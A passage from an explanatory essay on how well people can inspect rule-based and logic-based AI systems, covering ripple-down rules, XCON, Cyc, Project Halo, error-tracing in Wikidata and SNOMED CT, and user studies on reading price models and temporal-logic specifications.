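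Some of the AT&T products that PROSE covered changed almost as fast as DEC's, where an estimated 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge changed each year. Wright and colleagues say their descriptions made the changes easier to handle. This is plausible, but they developed PROSE and were judging their own work.

### Exceptions attached to cases

A group in Sydney kept the rules and changed the way people added them. They started with GARVAN-ES1, a program that interpreted thyroid tests using about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses. In the survey *Knowledge maintenance*, Menzies (1999) recounts Paul Compton's experience that there was always one more important addition to make, even though the medicine was stable.

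According to *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, the maintainers also noticed that the experts who corrected the program never explained how they had reached a judgement. Instead, they justified it, and the justification depended on the context in which they were asked. Clancey had met much the same difficulty with MYCIN's physicians. Compton and his colleagues made use of this dependence on context by asking for a justification only when there was a particular case to discuss.

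In a method called ripple-down rules, the program stores each rule with the case that led an expert to write it. Suppose a pathologist has written the rule "If the level of thyroid-stimulating hormone is high, report an underactive thyroid". A new patient with a high level is already taking thyroid hormone, and the pathologist thinks the report should suggest that the dose is too low. The program shows the stored case beside the new one, and the pathologist picks a feature that distinguishes them, here the medication. The program then adds a new rule with that feature as its condition and attaches it to the old rule as an exception.

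The exception can change the report only for patients who would otherwise have received the old rule's conclusion. It cannot change the report for the stored case, because that case does not meet its condition. It may still be wrong for other patients who take the same hormone. When a pathologist sees a patient for whom it is wrong, they add an exception to the exception.

When the researchers rebuilt the GARVAN-ES1 rules in this form, they had about 550 simpler rules and could add ten an hour instead of about two a day. PEIRS, a hospital system that added comments to chemical pathology reports, went into routine use with about 200 rules and had more than 950 after nine months. A staff pathologist did all the maintenance as part of his ordinary work and needed no programming skills. The hospital stopped using PEIRS only because its new information system could not exchange cases with it.

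A large private pathology practice with laboratories in Australia and Asia later used ripple-down rules commercially. It interpreted about 6.3 million cases with seven of its knowledge bases, which contained 16,558 rules in total. Pathologists spent 353 hours adding these rules, or 77 seconds per rule. At that speed, one person could have revised half of XCON's 6,200 rules in under two weeks. This comparison overstates the advantage of ripple-down rules, however, because a pathology comment depends on one patient's results, while XCON made about a thousand decisions in a typical configuration, many of which depended on earlier ones.

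The figures still show that more than ten thousand rules need not be very hard to maintain. But the method is fast partly because nobody has to understand the whole rule base. The pathologist looks only at one comment, one new case and one stored case. A rule several levels down may have a single short condition, but it applies only if every rule it is an exception to also matches and none of its own exceptions do. The program can easily print that path for a given patient, so its decisions are traceable, but it is harder to predict its comments on patients in general.

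### Checks that a program can make

A computer can compare nineteen million pairs of rules, which is too many for a person. A program can find contradictory and redundant rules, and it can also check reachability by looking for any rule with a condition that no input or other rule can ever satisfy. A map of which rules feed which others, like the one Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed, would supply much of the information for the reachability check.

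Comparing even two rules can be difficult. To check whether one rule is a special case of another, a program has to match their variables, and Yen and colleagues point out that the number of possible matchings grows exponentially with the number of variables. CLASP reduces the search by using information about how classes are related, for instance that every father is a person.

A reachability check would miss the delivery robot's fault, since the rule for fetching parcels matches but never fires. Other methods compare what the rules imply with known results. Menzies gives the example of a small economic theory that combines two experts' opinions. One expert believes that higher foreign sales raise a company's profits, and the other believes they lower profits. A checking program called HT4 splits the theory into internally consistent versions, then counts how many observed outcomes each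 one can explain. The version in which profits rise explains all three outcomes, and the other explains two.

Menzies reports that this approach found previously unnoticed errors in theories about nerves and glands published in refereed international journals. Surprisingly, the data that exposed the errors were the same data the original papers had presented to support the theories. Menzies criticizes maintenance tools built on the assumption that flaws become obvious once people express knowledge at a high enough level, and these errors illustrate why.

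### What XCON was for

Despite these difficulties, XCON's purpose remained clear. It completed orders and worked out where the parts went. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts its accuracy at 95 to 98 percent over 80,000 orders by 1986. Technicians built computers from its diagrams, so they could notice if a cable was missing. Maintainers complained that they could not easily tell what an edit would do, which is evidence that XCON was hard to predict but doesn't suggest that it was pursuing some other goal.

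People knew what R1 was for because they had commissioned it and used its output. They could have learned much less from its rules. About 100 of the rules that McDermott's team deleted in 1980 had tested whether R1 had achieved a goal. These were unnecessary because R1 could work on each subtask until no more rules matched. The rewrite made R1 easier to understand, but it removed many of the statements where an inspector might have looked for R1's goals.

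Even a well-understood purpose could be the wrong one. One of the main reasons DEC had wanted R1 was to add missing parts to incomplete orders, but in July 1980 a factory manager complained that it did this. The factory normally assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and R1's diagrams couldn't be used to assemble them until McDermott and two DEC engineers added the second pass.

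A harder problem is that an inspector could read one of PROSE's constraints correctly, and trace a rejected order back to it, without finding out what purpose it served. Most of the constraints followed from the physical structure of the equipment, but Wright and colleagues mention that others came from marketing, from efforts to make products easier to order, or from the need to keep manufacturing costs down. A constraint limiting a shelf to seven circuit packs could look the same whether the shelf had only seven slots or the marketing department wanted to sell more shelves.

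## Did Cyc and large knowledge graphs stay understandable?

PROSE's descriptions of telephone equipment were true regardless of what the program had done before, so its maintainers avoided some of the trouble they would have had with XCON's rules. Cyc applies the same idea to common sense. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 to record everyday knowledge as separate logical statements. These statements have no firing order to learn, but a reader must work out what follows from a very large number of them together.

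### Common sense, written by hand

In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gives examples of the statements in the system. People must be awake to eat. Noses are usually visible, but hearts are not. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. By 1995 his team had spent a hundred person-years entering about a million such statements, which used about 100,000 basic concepts.

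Almost all of these statements have exceptions. A heart surgeon sees hearts, and nobody sees noses in total darkness. Cyc therefore places each statement in one or more contexts, called microtheories, which make different assumptions and may contradict one another. For example, Jedi exist in the *Star Wars* context but not in the real-world context. Contexts also keep statements short, since a statement in the 2023 context does not have to mention the year.

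Cyc's contexts improve on the delivery robot's rules because they have names and the program can reason about them, whereas the order of the robot's rules implicitly restricted when each one applied. But a context can't list all its assumptions. Lenat and Marcus say in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) that statements in the same context share a vast number of details that nobody will ever write down.

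Cyc's statements originally carried certainty numbers, as MYCIN's rules did. Lenat's team dropped them because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and builders of such systems tend to adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another. Cyc now treats most statements as true by default and weighs the arguments for and against each answer. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, but in Lenat and Marcus's example most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque. Cyc prefers the argument for Basque because it is more specific. An inspector can see which argument Cyc preferred and why, which was impossible with the 0.4 in MYCIN's steroids rule.

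### Eleven hundred reasoners

According to Lenat and Marcus, by 2023 Cyc contained tens of millions of handwritten statements in about 10,000 named contexts and had taken 2,000 person-years to build. Its language, CycL, can express far more than the labelled links of a knowledge graph. It has variables and quantifiers ("every" and "some"), and it allows statements about other statements and about what people believe or want.

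General methods of reasoning in such a rich language are extremely slow, so Cyc uses special-purpose reasoners. It had 20 of them in 1989 and more than 1,100 in 2023. Many keep their own copy of the relevant knowledge in a format suited to their task. To establish that Austin is in the Milky Way, for example, a general theorem prover would follow a long chain of "located in" statements, but one of Cyc's reasoners works out all such consequences in advance and looks up the answer. Another balances chemical equations. At each step, Cyc uses the most efficient reasoner that can make progress, and it repeats this until it has an answer or runs out of time.

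Cyc used its general theorem prover only as a last resort. Lenat noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and his team switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper.

Cyc can print every step of an argument, with the source of each fact and rule. Lenat and Marcus ask whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc assumes the person is not smiling and derives a contradiction from everyday statements: a daughter is one's child, people love their children, a first step is an accomplishment, the accomplishments of people we love make us happy, and happy people smile. Each is only usually true, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof.

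Tracing how Cyc reached an answer is much easier than predicting what it will answer. Even when a conclusion follows from Cyc's statements, Cyc may not reach it, because that also depends on which reasoners apply and how much time the application allows. Lenat acknowledged in 1995 that his team had given up the guarantee of finding every conclusion in exchange for speed and a more expressive language. A fast reasoner also works from its own copy of the knowledge, so an inspector who reads a clear statement in CycL still needs to know that the copy agrees with it.

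### What outsiders could find out

In *Evaluating CYC* (2016), Ernest Davis, a New York University computer scientist who works on common-sense reasoning, tried to work out how anyone outside Cycorp, Cyc's developer, could assess the system. He could give the size of the public versions. OpenCyc 4.0, released in 2012, had 239,000 concepts and just over two million facts, mostly about which classes belong to which. ResearchCyc, available under licence, had 500,000 concepts and five million facts.

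Davis could establish little else. The last extensive description of Cyc was a 1990 book, which dealt more with its architecture than its content. By all reports, newcomers found the program hard to use and its internals even harder to inspect. Very few examples of its reasoning were in print, and most were simple. Davis did not know how Cycorp checked that a new statement had not spoiled older results. Other researchers had found that the hierarchy of microtheories was 50 levels deep in places, and he could not tell whether this was deliberate, unavoidable or careless.

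Davis assumed that nearly all of Cyc's statements were true, since people had written them by hand. His one suspicion was that different authors had used the same symbol in slightly different senses, so two statements might each be true only in the sense its own author intended. He thought only a very careful analysis would detect this.

He estimated that a proper evaluation would need four or five experts, each spending several months on it over a couple of years, and a good deal of help from Cycorp. He was certain only that Cyc's customers were reasonably satisfied, because they had been paying for 30 years. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) still describes Cyc as closed, proprietary and complex.

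Some of this comes from secrecy rather than a weakness of logic, and Cycorp could have solved that part by publishing more. Size is a separate obstacle. A person reading one statement every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need almost five years to read the five million facts in ResearchCyc, not counting the time to check what follows from them.

### Three systems sit a chemistry exam

Chemistry professors graded Cyc's explanations in Project Halo, a trial funded by the company Vulcan, which published the results in 2004. According to *Project Halo Update*, Vulcan wanted to assess the state of the art in knowledge representation. It asked three teams of AI experts to encode 70 pages of the syllabus for Advanced Placement chemistry, an American school course that can earn university credit. The teams were from Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise and a group led by the research institute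 SRI International.

The teams had four months before Vulcan locked their systems away and released an exam of 100 new questions with 168 separately graded parts. The teams translated the questions into their own formal languages by hand, and a committee checked that they had not added any extra help. Three professors marked each answer twice, once for correctness and once for the justification printed with it.

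| System | Correctness | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% |

Vulcan had deliberately set a difficult test and was impressed by the results. SRI's score corresponded to a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, enough for credit at many good universities. The justification scores understate the quality of the explanations, because systems rarely earned marks for justifying a wrong or missing answer. The justification score was about 73 percent of the correctness score for SRI and Ontoprise, and 65 percent for Cycorp.

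The professors rarely found an error in Cyc's explanations, but they complained about the length. Cyc could turn any step of a proof, however trivial, into English, and it included every line of arithmetic. Some of its justifications ran to more than 16 pages, with the important chemistry somewhere in the middle. One professor remarked that no question on the exam needed more than half a page of reasoning.

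SRI's explanations were shorter because engineers had decided beforehand what to leave out. They gave each important rule a template that contained the text to print and listed the supporting facts worth explaining. For a question about mixing nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide, the system explained in about ten lines that the two compounds exchange ions and form nickel hydroxide, which settles out as a solid because it does not dissolve in water.

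The shorter answer is better for a student, but it may be worse for an inspector looking for something the builders did not expect, because the builders chose which steps to show. The 16-page version leaves out much less, but few people would read it to the end.

The trial also revealed errors in the knowledge itself. SRI's engineers had written that only positively charged ions can be Lewis acids, a class of substances that accept electrons. Any chemist reading that statement would have known it was false and could have corrected it at once. In another failure, none of the systems could properly explain the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of the formula. They had the relevant knowledge but no method for comparing two concepts, and nobody would have discovered that gap by reading the statements about either concept.

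Encoding the syllabus cost each team about $10,000 a page. In the next stage, Vulcan tried to have scientists encode the knowledge themselves.

### Lassie the species

Volunteers and automated programs write Wikidata, a free knowledge graph that began in 2012 and now has more than 120 million entries. Anyone can look up an entry and read its links. The writer Douglas Adams, for example, is an instance of "human", and "human" is a subclass of "person".

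Subclass links pass members upwards, so Adams is also a person, but instance links do not. Lassie is a dog, and the dog is a species, but Lassie is not a species. If an editor makes "dog" a subclass of "species" instead of an instance of it, Lassie and every other dog in the collection become species.

Editors make this kind of mistake very often. *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (Patel-Schneider and Doğan, 2024) cites earlier counts of classes recorded as both an instance and a subclass of another class: 15,177 in early 2016 and 2,035,434 a little over five years later, many of them in biology. Neither Wikidata's considerable growth in that time nor the second count's use of a filtered copy of the data seems likely to explain the 134-fold increase.

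In June 2024, their own queries found 120 entries that were listed as instances of themselves. This was correct for only seven very general entries, such as "entity", since the concept of an entity is itself an entity. The other 113 included several people. Elsewhere, "Bennifer", the tabloid name for Jennifer Lopez and Ben Affleck as a couple, was listed as an instance of Jennifer Lopez.

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, Zhao and Takeda (2025) drew random samples of 100 entries from six fields and repeated this five times. At least 40 percent of the entries in most fields had structural errors of this type, rising to between 80 and nearly 100 percent in some, such as genetics and geography. These percentages overstate how much of Wikidata is wrong in a way that would matter to a user, because the standard was very strict and,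 as Zhao and Takeda point out, some of the inconsistencies reflect concepts that really do have several sides.

A reader could catch the "Bennifer" error by looking at a single link. Other errors appear only when someone combines several links, and Wikidata leaves it to users to work out what its statements imply. An editor can therefore add a false conclusion about thousands of entries without seeing it.

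### Tracing one false conclusion

Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024), in *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, describe a short chain of this sort. An artificial lake is a lake, and a lake is a natural object. Both links seem reasonable, and together they make an artificial lake a natural object. But Wikidata also classes it as an artificial object and states elsewhere that nothing can be both, so taken literally, these statements entail that there are no artificial lakes.

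Programs for editing ontologies can find the statements responsible for such a conclusion. They look for a justification, which is a set of statements that entails the conclusion and has no smaller subset that also entails it. A conclusion may have several justifications, and they can differ in size.

The simplest way to find one is to remove statements one at a time and use a reasoning program to check, after each removal, whether the conclusion still follows. A statement goes back in only if the conclusion no longer follows without it. Here is the procedure for the lakes, with one irrelevant statement added.

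| Statement removed | Do the rest still rule out artificial lakes? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every lake is a body of water | Yes | Leave it out |
| Every artificial lake is a lake | No | Put it back |
| Every lake is a natural object | No | Put it back |
| Every artificial lake is an artificial object | No | Put it back |
| Nothing is both natural and artificial | No | Put it back |

The four statements that went back in are the justification.

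For a million statements this would take a million checks, but a tool can use shortcuts. It can first discard statements that have no bearing on the terms in the conclusion. It can also list the statements and find, by repeated halving, the shortest opening stretch that entails the conclusion. The last statement in that stretch must belong to a justification, so the tool keeps it, discards everything after it, and searches the earlier part of the list for the next one. Each search takes about 20 checks for a million statements, so a justification of four statements takes about 80.

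To find the other justifications, the tool deletes each statement in the first one in turn and searches again without it. This works because every other justification must lack at least one statement from the first. But the number of justifications can grow very quickly. A chain of ten steps with two alternative links for each step gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to reach the same conclusion.

Justifications have been especially useful in medicine, where ontologies are large and mistakes can be serious. SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for health records with more than 300,000 concepts, once entailed that amputating a finger was a kind of amputating a hand. Slightly simplified, the reasons were these:

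1. Amputation of a finger is an amputation at the site "finger structure".
2. "Finger structure" is a kind of "hand structure", a term that covers the hand and all its parts.
3. Any amputation at the site "hand structure" is an amputation of the hand.

The first two are fine. The third should have used the term for the entire hand. Someone browsing hundreds of thousands of definitions would be unlikely to notice this mistake, but it is fairly easy to see in a list of three. This doesn't show whether people can reliably follow longer justifications.

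A justification shows which statements together produce the conclusion, but not which of them is wrong. Doğan and Patel-Schneider mention two solutions for the lake example. An editor could create a new class for natural lakes and classify only those as natural objects, or could decide that artificial lakes are not lakes. The choice depends on whether the editor thinks artificial lakes should count as lakes.

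### Ten million violations and one gene

Doğan and Patel-Schneider looked for the most general class at which each conflict in Wikidata appears, which they call a culprit, instead of computing justifications for the whole graph. In August 2024 they counted about ten million cases where an entry or class fell under two classes that should share no members. These came from only 14,480 culprits.

Of those, 10,656 came from a single confusion. Editors had used "gene" both for a sequence of bases, which is abstract information, and for a physical molecule, but Wikidata has a rule that nothing is both abstract and concrete. The search did not flag "gene" itself, because only its subclasses were also listed as concrete objects. Doğan and Patel-Schneider found that removing the links that made "gene" abstract would clear all 10,656 culprits. Any justification for one of these conflicts would therefore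 contain at least one of those links, so an editor who started from a single obscure gene could still have found the mistake. They had not yet removed the links, to avoid disturbing the rest of their investigation.

Other repairs have gone less smoothly. Patel-Schneider and Doğan broke all 113 faulty loops in July 2024, along with some others they found later. The number of classes with implausibly deep chains of instances below them (at least five links) then fell from 1,413 to 722. They also tried to fix a conflict in chemistry. A class of individual things, such as "ship", is first-order. A class of such classes is second-order, a class of those is third-order, and no class with members can be two of these at once. Yet 3,159 classes were classified as both second- and third-order. Removing one link removed a source of conflict for more than 3,000 of them, but when the queries ran again,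 the number of classes in conflict had risen to 3,446. This was partly because an editor has to break every justification for a false conclusion to get rid of it, and "protein family" was still second-order by one route and third-order by another.

*WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026) found that on 9 May 2026, a class in Wikidata had on average 75 different paths to the top of the hierarchy. It also reports about six million violations of type constraints, which limit the kinds of things a relation can join. Many of the facts involved are true. For instance, Wikidata lists *The Mask* as a notable work of Max, and flags this as a violation because Max is an animal and the constraint doesn't allow animals.

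A volunteer task force is cleaning up the classes, but its work is slow because editors have to agree on each change. Zhao and Takeda have built a tool that gives editors a risk score for any entry, based on how many parent classes it has, how far apart those classes are and how much they differ in generality.

Peng and colleagues instead produced a separate, cleaned copy by asking three language models about each subclass link in both directions. One link made "video work" a subclass of "video recording", which Wikidata describes as a technique. Further links led to "condition", so every film was classed as a condition. The models rejected the first link in both directions, and the program cut it. The finished copy has 35,000 classes, down from 4.2 million, and an average of five paths to the top, down from 75. It keeps about 93 percent of the facts the team started with.

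The program left out every fact that violated a type constraint, so the copy is consistent, but it can still contain false facts of the right type. The models also assessed each link separately. Peng and colleagues give the example of "book", which is correctly a subclass of "communications media" but, through further links, also ends up as a kind of "state". Human readers have the same difficulty with the lakes, and a language model that is given one link at a time does no better.

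Five paths are still far easier to check than 75, so the smaller copy helps someone who wants to know why the graph places films where it does. The errors remain in Wikidata itself until its editors remove them.

### Facts without aims

An inspector with an error-free copy of Wikidata and a justification for every conclusion would know what a program that relied on the graph was likely to take as true, but not what the program was for. A hospital could use the graph's facts about diseases to choose treatments, and an insurer could use the same facts to decide whom to turn away.

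Cyc's contents can look like goals. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, Vladimir Putin wants the United States to worry about a blockade of Taiwan, and CycL can express this precisely. Searching Cyc for "wants" might therefore find many goals, but they would belong to the people and countries it has information about, because storing a statement about a goal does not give Cyc that goal.

CycL can also describe the inference engine's current goal and the reason for it, which is closer to what an inspector needs. But Cyc mostly works on people's questions, so this record would lead back to a question, much as MYCIN's chain of goals led back to finding the best therapy. Davis lists intelligence analysis among Cyc's reported applications. If an analyst asked Cyc who could have been in a certain city on a certain day, the record would include the reason for every step towards the answer, but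 not what the analyst meant to do with it.

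## Can people find faults by reading rules and logic?

Most of the evidence about MYCIN, XCON and Cyc comes from people who built, maintained or studied those systems. Experimenters can test readers more directly by showing them how a system with known faults works and counting how many notice the faults.

### Three bathrooms and one bedroom

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices in New York. Most had help from a simple model that multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. One version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Another used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the model's fixed numbers and others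 saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their answers came from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, even though they are odd in a home that size, so its price was much too high. People who could see the model's numbers were shown the information that explained the error, but their own estimates stayed closer to the model's price than those of people who saw only the prediction.

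Seeing the two-number version made people better at guessing what the model would predict, but people who saw all eight numbers guessed worse than those who saw none.

The second experiment cut all prices to a tenth, in case New York prices were confusing people, and got much the same results. In the third, participants priced every apartment themselves before they heard about the model, and the people who saw its numbers no longer did worse on the unusual apartment. In the fourth, half the participants saw a warning in red that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Again, people who saw the model's numbers corrected it less when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when there was one.

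Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the strange apartment because the numbers gave them too much to look at. They also considered whether people became attached to their own guess of the model's prediction. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap remained in the fourth experiment, which dropped the guessing step.

The participants who did worse when they could read the model were members of the public, paid a flat fee with no bonus for accuracy, and they were pricing apartments rather than auditing a model. The researchers, who were trying to break the model, saw from its numbers that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed apartments to exploit this. They say this would have been harder with a black box.

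### Capture the flag

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell from a robot's written specification if the robot will do what they want. This is closer to inspecting an intention than reading a price model is, because a price model has no goals. The specification was a set of conditions that every plan the robot made had to meet. It was written in signal temporal logic, which places conditions on measured quantities over periods of time. For example, a formula might require a quantity *z* to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

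The 62 participants were mostly volunteers from the general public, with some from research groups in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each participant looked at a series of capture-the-flag boards. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could meet it or some plans that met it would lose. They earned extra money for correct answers.

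On average, participants got 13.6 out of 30 right, or 45 percent. Random guessing among the three answers would score about 33 percent, and answering "valid" every time would score about 50 percent, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants answered "valid" more often than "invalid", whether the specification was sound or allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. But a specification is valid only if every plan it allows wins, so an inspector looking for a hidden goal has to find a plan that loses.

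Each participant saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the result. People tended to prefer the English. They disagreed most about the trees, which some found the hardest format and others the easiest.

Expertise helped a little. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Siu told MIT News that formal methods might make systems interpretable in some abstract sense, but "not for anything close to practical system validation". The results support him for untrained users, but they are weaker evidence about experts, because there were so few in the study and, as the paper acknowledges, experts don't necessarily practise checking specifications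 by hand.

The same paper reviews 25 publications from 2012 to 2022 that said temporal logic was interpretable by people. None had tested this on anyone other than its authors.

In *STL*, a follow-up with a similar game, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people judge specifications more accurately. Some of the 55 participants had to draw three routes that met the specification and won before they could answer "valid", or one that met it and lost before they could answer "invalid". One group also had a program that told them whether each route met the specification. A control group answered without drawing routes.

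Average accuracy was 65 percent, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The average was higher than in the first study, but there were now only two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50 percent. The scoring may have hidden some benefit for the group with the program. Its members could give up and guess after three failed attempts at a route, and the researchers marked every such guess as wrong.

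### What "until" means

Part of the difficulty is in reading single formulas. Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run of a system as a sequence of steps and has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies how people misread it. The work began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake in introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

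One formula that people often get wrong is *x* U *y*, read "*x* until *y*". It is true if *y* holds at some step and *x* holds at every step before that one. For example, the specification for the delivery robot might say "charging until full".

| What the robot does | Is "charging until full" true? |
|---|---|
| Charges for two steps, then is full and stops charging | Yes |
| Charges for ever, with a meter that never reads full | No |
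| Charges for two steps, then is full but still charging | Yes |
| Is full at the first step and never charges | Yes |
| Charges, is full, then charges and checks its sensors for ever | Yes |

Many readers get the second row wrong because they forget that *y* has to happen. Everyday English encourages the mistake. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "not(cookie) until homework-done". A child who never does the homework and never gets a cookie has obeyed the rule as most parents would mean it, but has broken the formula.

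Readers who think that *x* has to stop when *y* starts will get the third row wrong. The last row is the loop that the delivery robot repeated all Monday morning. The formula puts no condition on what happens after the battery is first full, so a reader who thinks it guarantees that the robot will then make its deliveries is mistaken.

In one survey by Greenman and colleagues, about half of the 57 students made the second-row mistake. In another, where students explained their reasoning aloud, 9 of the 11 made it. Two of the 29 researchers surveyed also made it, though each researcher answered only nine questions.

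Students in these surveys described formulas in English incorrectly 23 to 24 percent of the time, and researchers did so 15 percent of the time. Both groups made more mistakes when writing formulas, with students getting 47 percent wrong and researchers 28 percent. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues report a later survey that included 24 people reached through a specialist symposium on temporal logic. These people got 20 percent of their descriptions and 34 percent of their formulas wrong.

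People also think a formula guarantees more than it does. One question used a formula meaning that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. Several people wrongly said that the light blinks forever. The formula is also true if the light never comes on, because its condition is then never met. Greenman and colleagues suggest that people might have avoided this error if the question had also asked for one run that fits the formula and one that doesn't. The experiment by Hurley and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough, at least for longer specifications.

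Reading one formula is still much easier than judging a whole specification. Siu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a similar pattern among students learning Z, another specification language. The students were right 89 percent of the time about symbols, 79 percent about logical implications and 63 percent about incomplete operations.

They also describe research by Rick Vinter and colleagues, who found that even people trained in Z sometimes fell back on everyday reasoning shortcuts, especially when a specification referred to things in the real world. This is a problem for anyone who wants readable goals, because a label like "parcel delivered" makes a rule easier to read but can also lead readers to assume things about parcels that the rule doesn't state.

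### Do length and layout matter?

The experiments give only mixed support to Lipton's worry that long lists of rules are hard to understand. People found the eight-number price model harder to predict than the two-number one. But in the first capture-the-flag study, where specifications ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, neither length nor depth of nesting had a significant effect on accuracy, though there was a slight trend towards more errors on the more complex specifications. Siu and colleagues suspect that other difficulties hid the effect, which is plausible, since people did badly even on short specifications. The models and specifications in these experiments were all far smaller than XCON's rule base.

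Layout may help people read rules correctly. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) reports a survey of 25 people with a background in science or engineering, who read instructions for a robotic arm that sorts blocks. They were faster and more accurate when the instructions were arranged in a hierarchy instead of as one ordinary formula. However, the researchers excluded people who scored badly on the objective questions, judging that they didn't understand temporal logic well enough. So the result applies to people who could already read the notation, who may not be the ones who most need help.

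The most encouraging result comes from *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), which gave people an interface for asking about the behaviour of a simulated driver. The interface encoded each query as a formula in temporal logic. Participants had no training in logic, but they could generally choose the correct description of a query from four options, and the correct query for a description from four options. Their errors included mixing up which car was behind which, and some participants ignored the constraints that a query placed on the driver's behaviour.

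Choosing among four descriptions tests whether a query is readable. It doesn't require working out everything a set of conditions allows, which was the task in capture the flag.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build models they can understand from the start, instead of building opaque models and then adding separate explanations. She thinks relying on such explanations is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do great harm. She discusses possible replacements for black boxes in criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision.

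She has also proposed a rule, described in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), that nobody should use a black box for any high-stakes decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. According to the survey, this would almost eliminate black boxes from such decisions, partly because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use one.

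The argument depends on readable models being accurate enough. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite several studies in which simple models matched complex ones, and their two-number and eight-number models both explained about 82 percent of the variation in prices. That is a modest example, since neither model was very complicated.

To find faults in a model, people also need to understand what its numbers refer to. They can object to a model that values a bathroom at $350,000 because they know what a bathroom is. The brightness of a single pixel means very little by itself, so a readable model of images first needs parts that a person can recognise. Faults are easiest to find when the data already come in meaningful columns, such as a patient's age or a borrower's income.

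The other half of the argument is that people will catch errors in a model they can read. The apartment experiments are evidence against this for ordinary users making a decision, but much weaker evidence against it for a specialist who has a week to look for faults before anyone uses the model. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites research by Kulesza and colleagues in which people got better at debugging a model when their idea of how it worked matched its behaviour. A readable model also lets an official check directly whether a sentencing tool uses race, although a stand-in for race, such as a home address, can be harder to spot.

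Rudin's proposal therefore looks strongest as a requirement for inspection in advance. Simply showing a busy hospital doctor the formula beside each recommendation may make things worse. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the workings until someone asks, warning people about unusual cases, and asking for their own judgement first.

### When a program does the reading

A program would have been better than people at capture the flag, because it can search for a losing plan even after it has found a winning one. Hurley and colleagues were able to design their game so that a program could check the answers, because "winning" has an exact definition.

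Outside a game, somebody has to provide that definition. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which checks that the requirements are what people actually want. Programs already do a great deal of verification, but validation still needs a person, who may have to read or write the kind of formulas that the surveys found so easy to get wrong.

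Language models can take over some of this work. *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models* describes SpecVerify, a tool that uses them to turn requirements into checks that a program can run. On nine systems from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin, its verification accuracy was 46.5 percent, comparable to that of an existing NASA tool, and it raised fewer false alarms. The models, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Llama, occasionally misread a specification. More recent models may well do better, but a misreading is still hard to catch if the person checking can't read the formula.

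Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by not asking people to read formulas. In their system, ARTEMIS, a language model translates an English requirement into several candidate formulas. The program then looks for a run that some candidates allow and others forbid, and the user judges whether that run is acceptable. Each answer rules out the candidates that are inconsistent with it.

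Suppose the requirement is "The robot should charge until its battery is full." One candidate might require that the battery eventually become full, and another might not. The second row of the table distinguishes them, and the user only has to say whether the robot may charge forever if its meter is stuck at 99 percent. If every question halved the number of remaining candidates, ten answers would be enough to choose among a thousand.

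On five collections of real safety-critical requirements, ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as the best existing methods and reduced manual checking work by a factor of up to 10.83. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a similar approach that can limit its questions to runs that are possible in the robot's environment.

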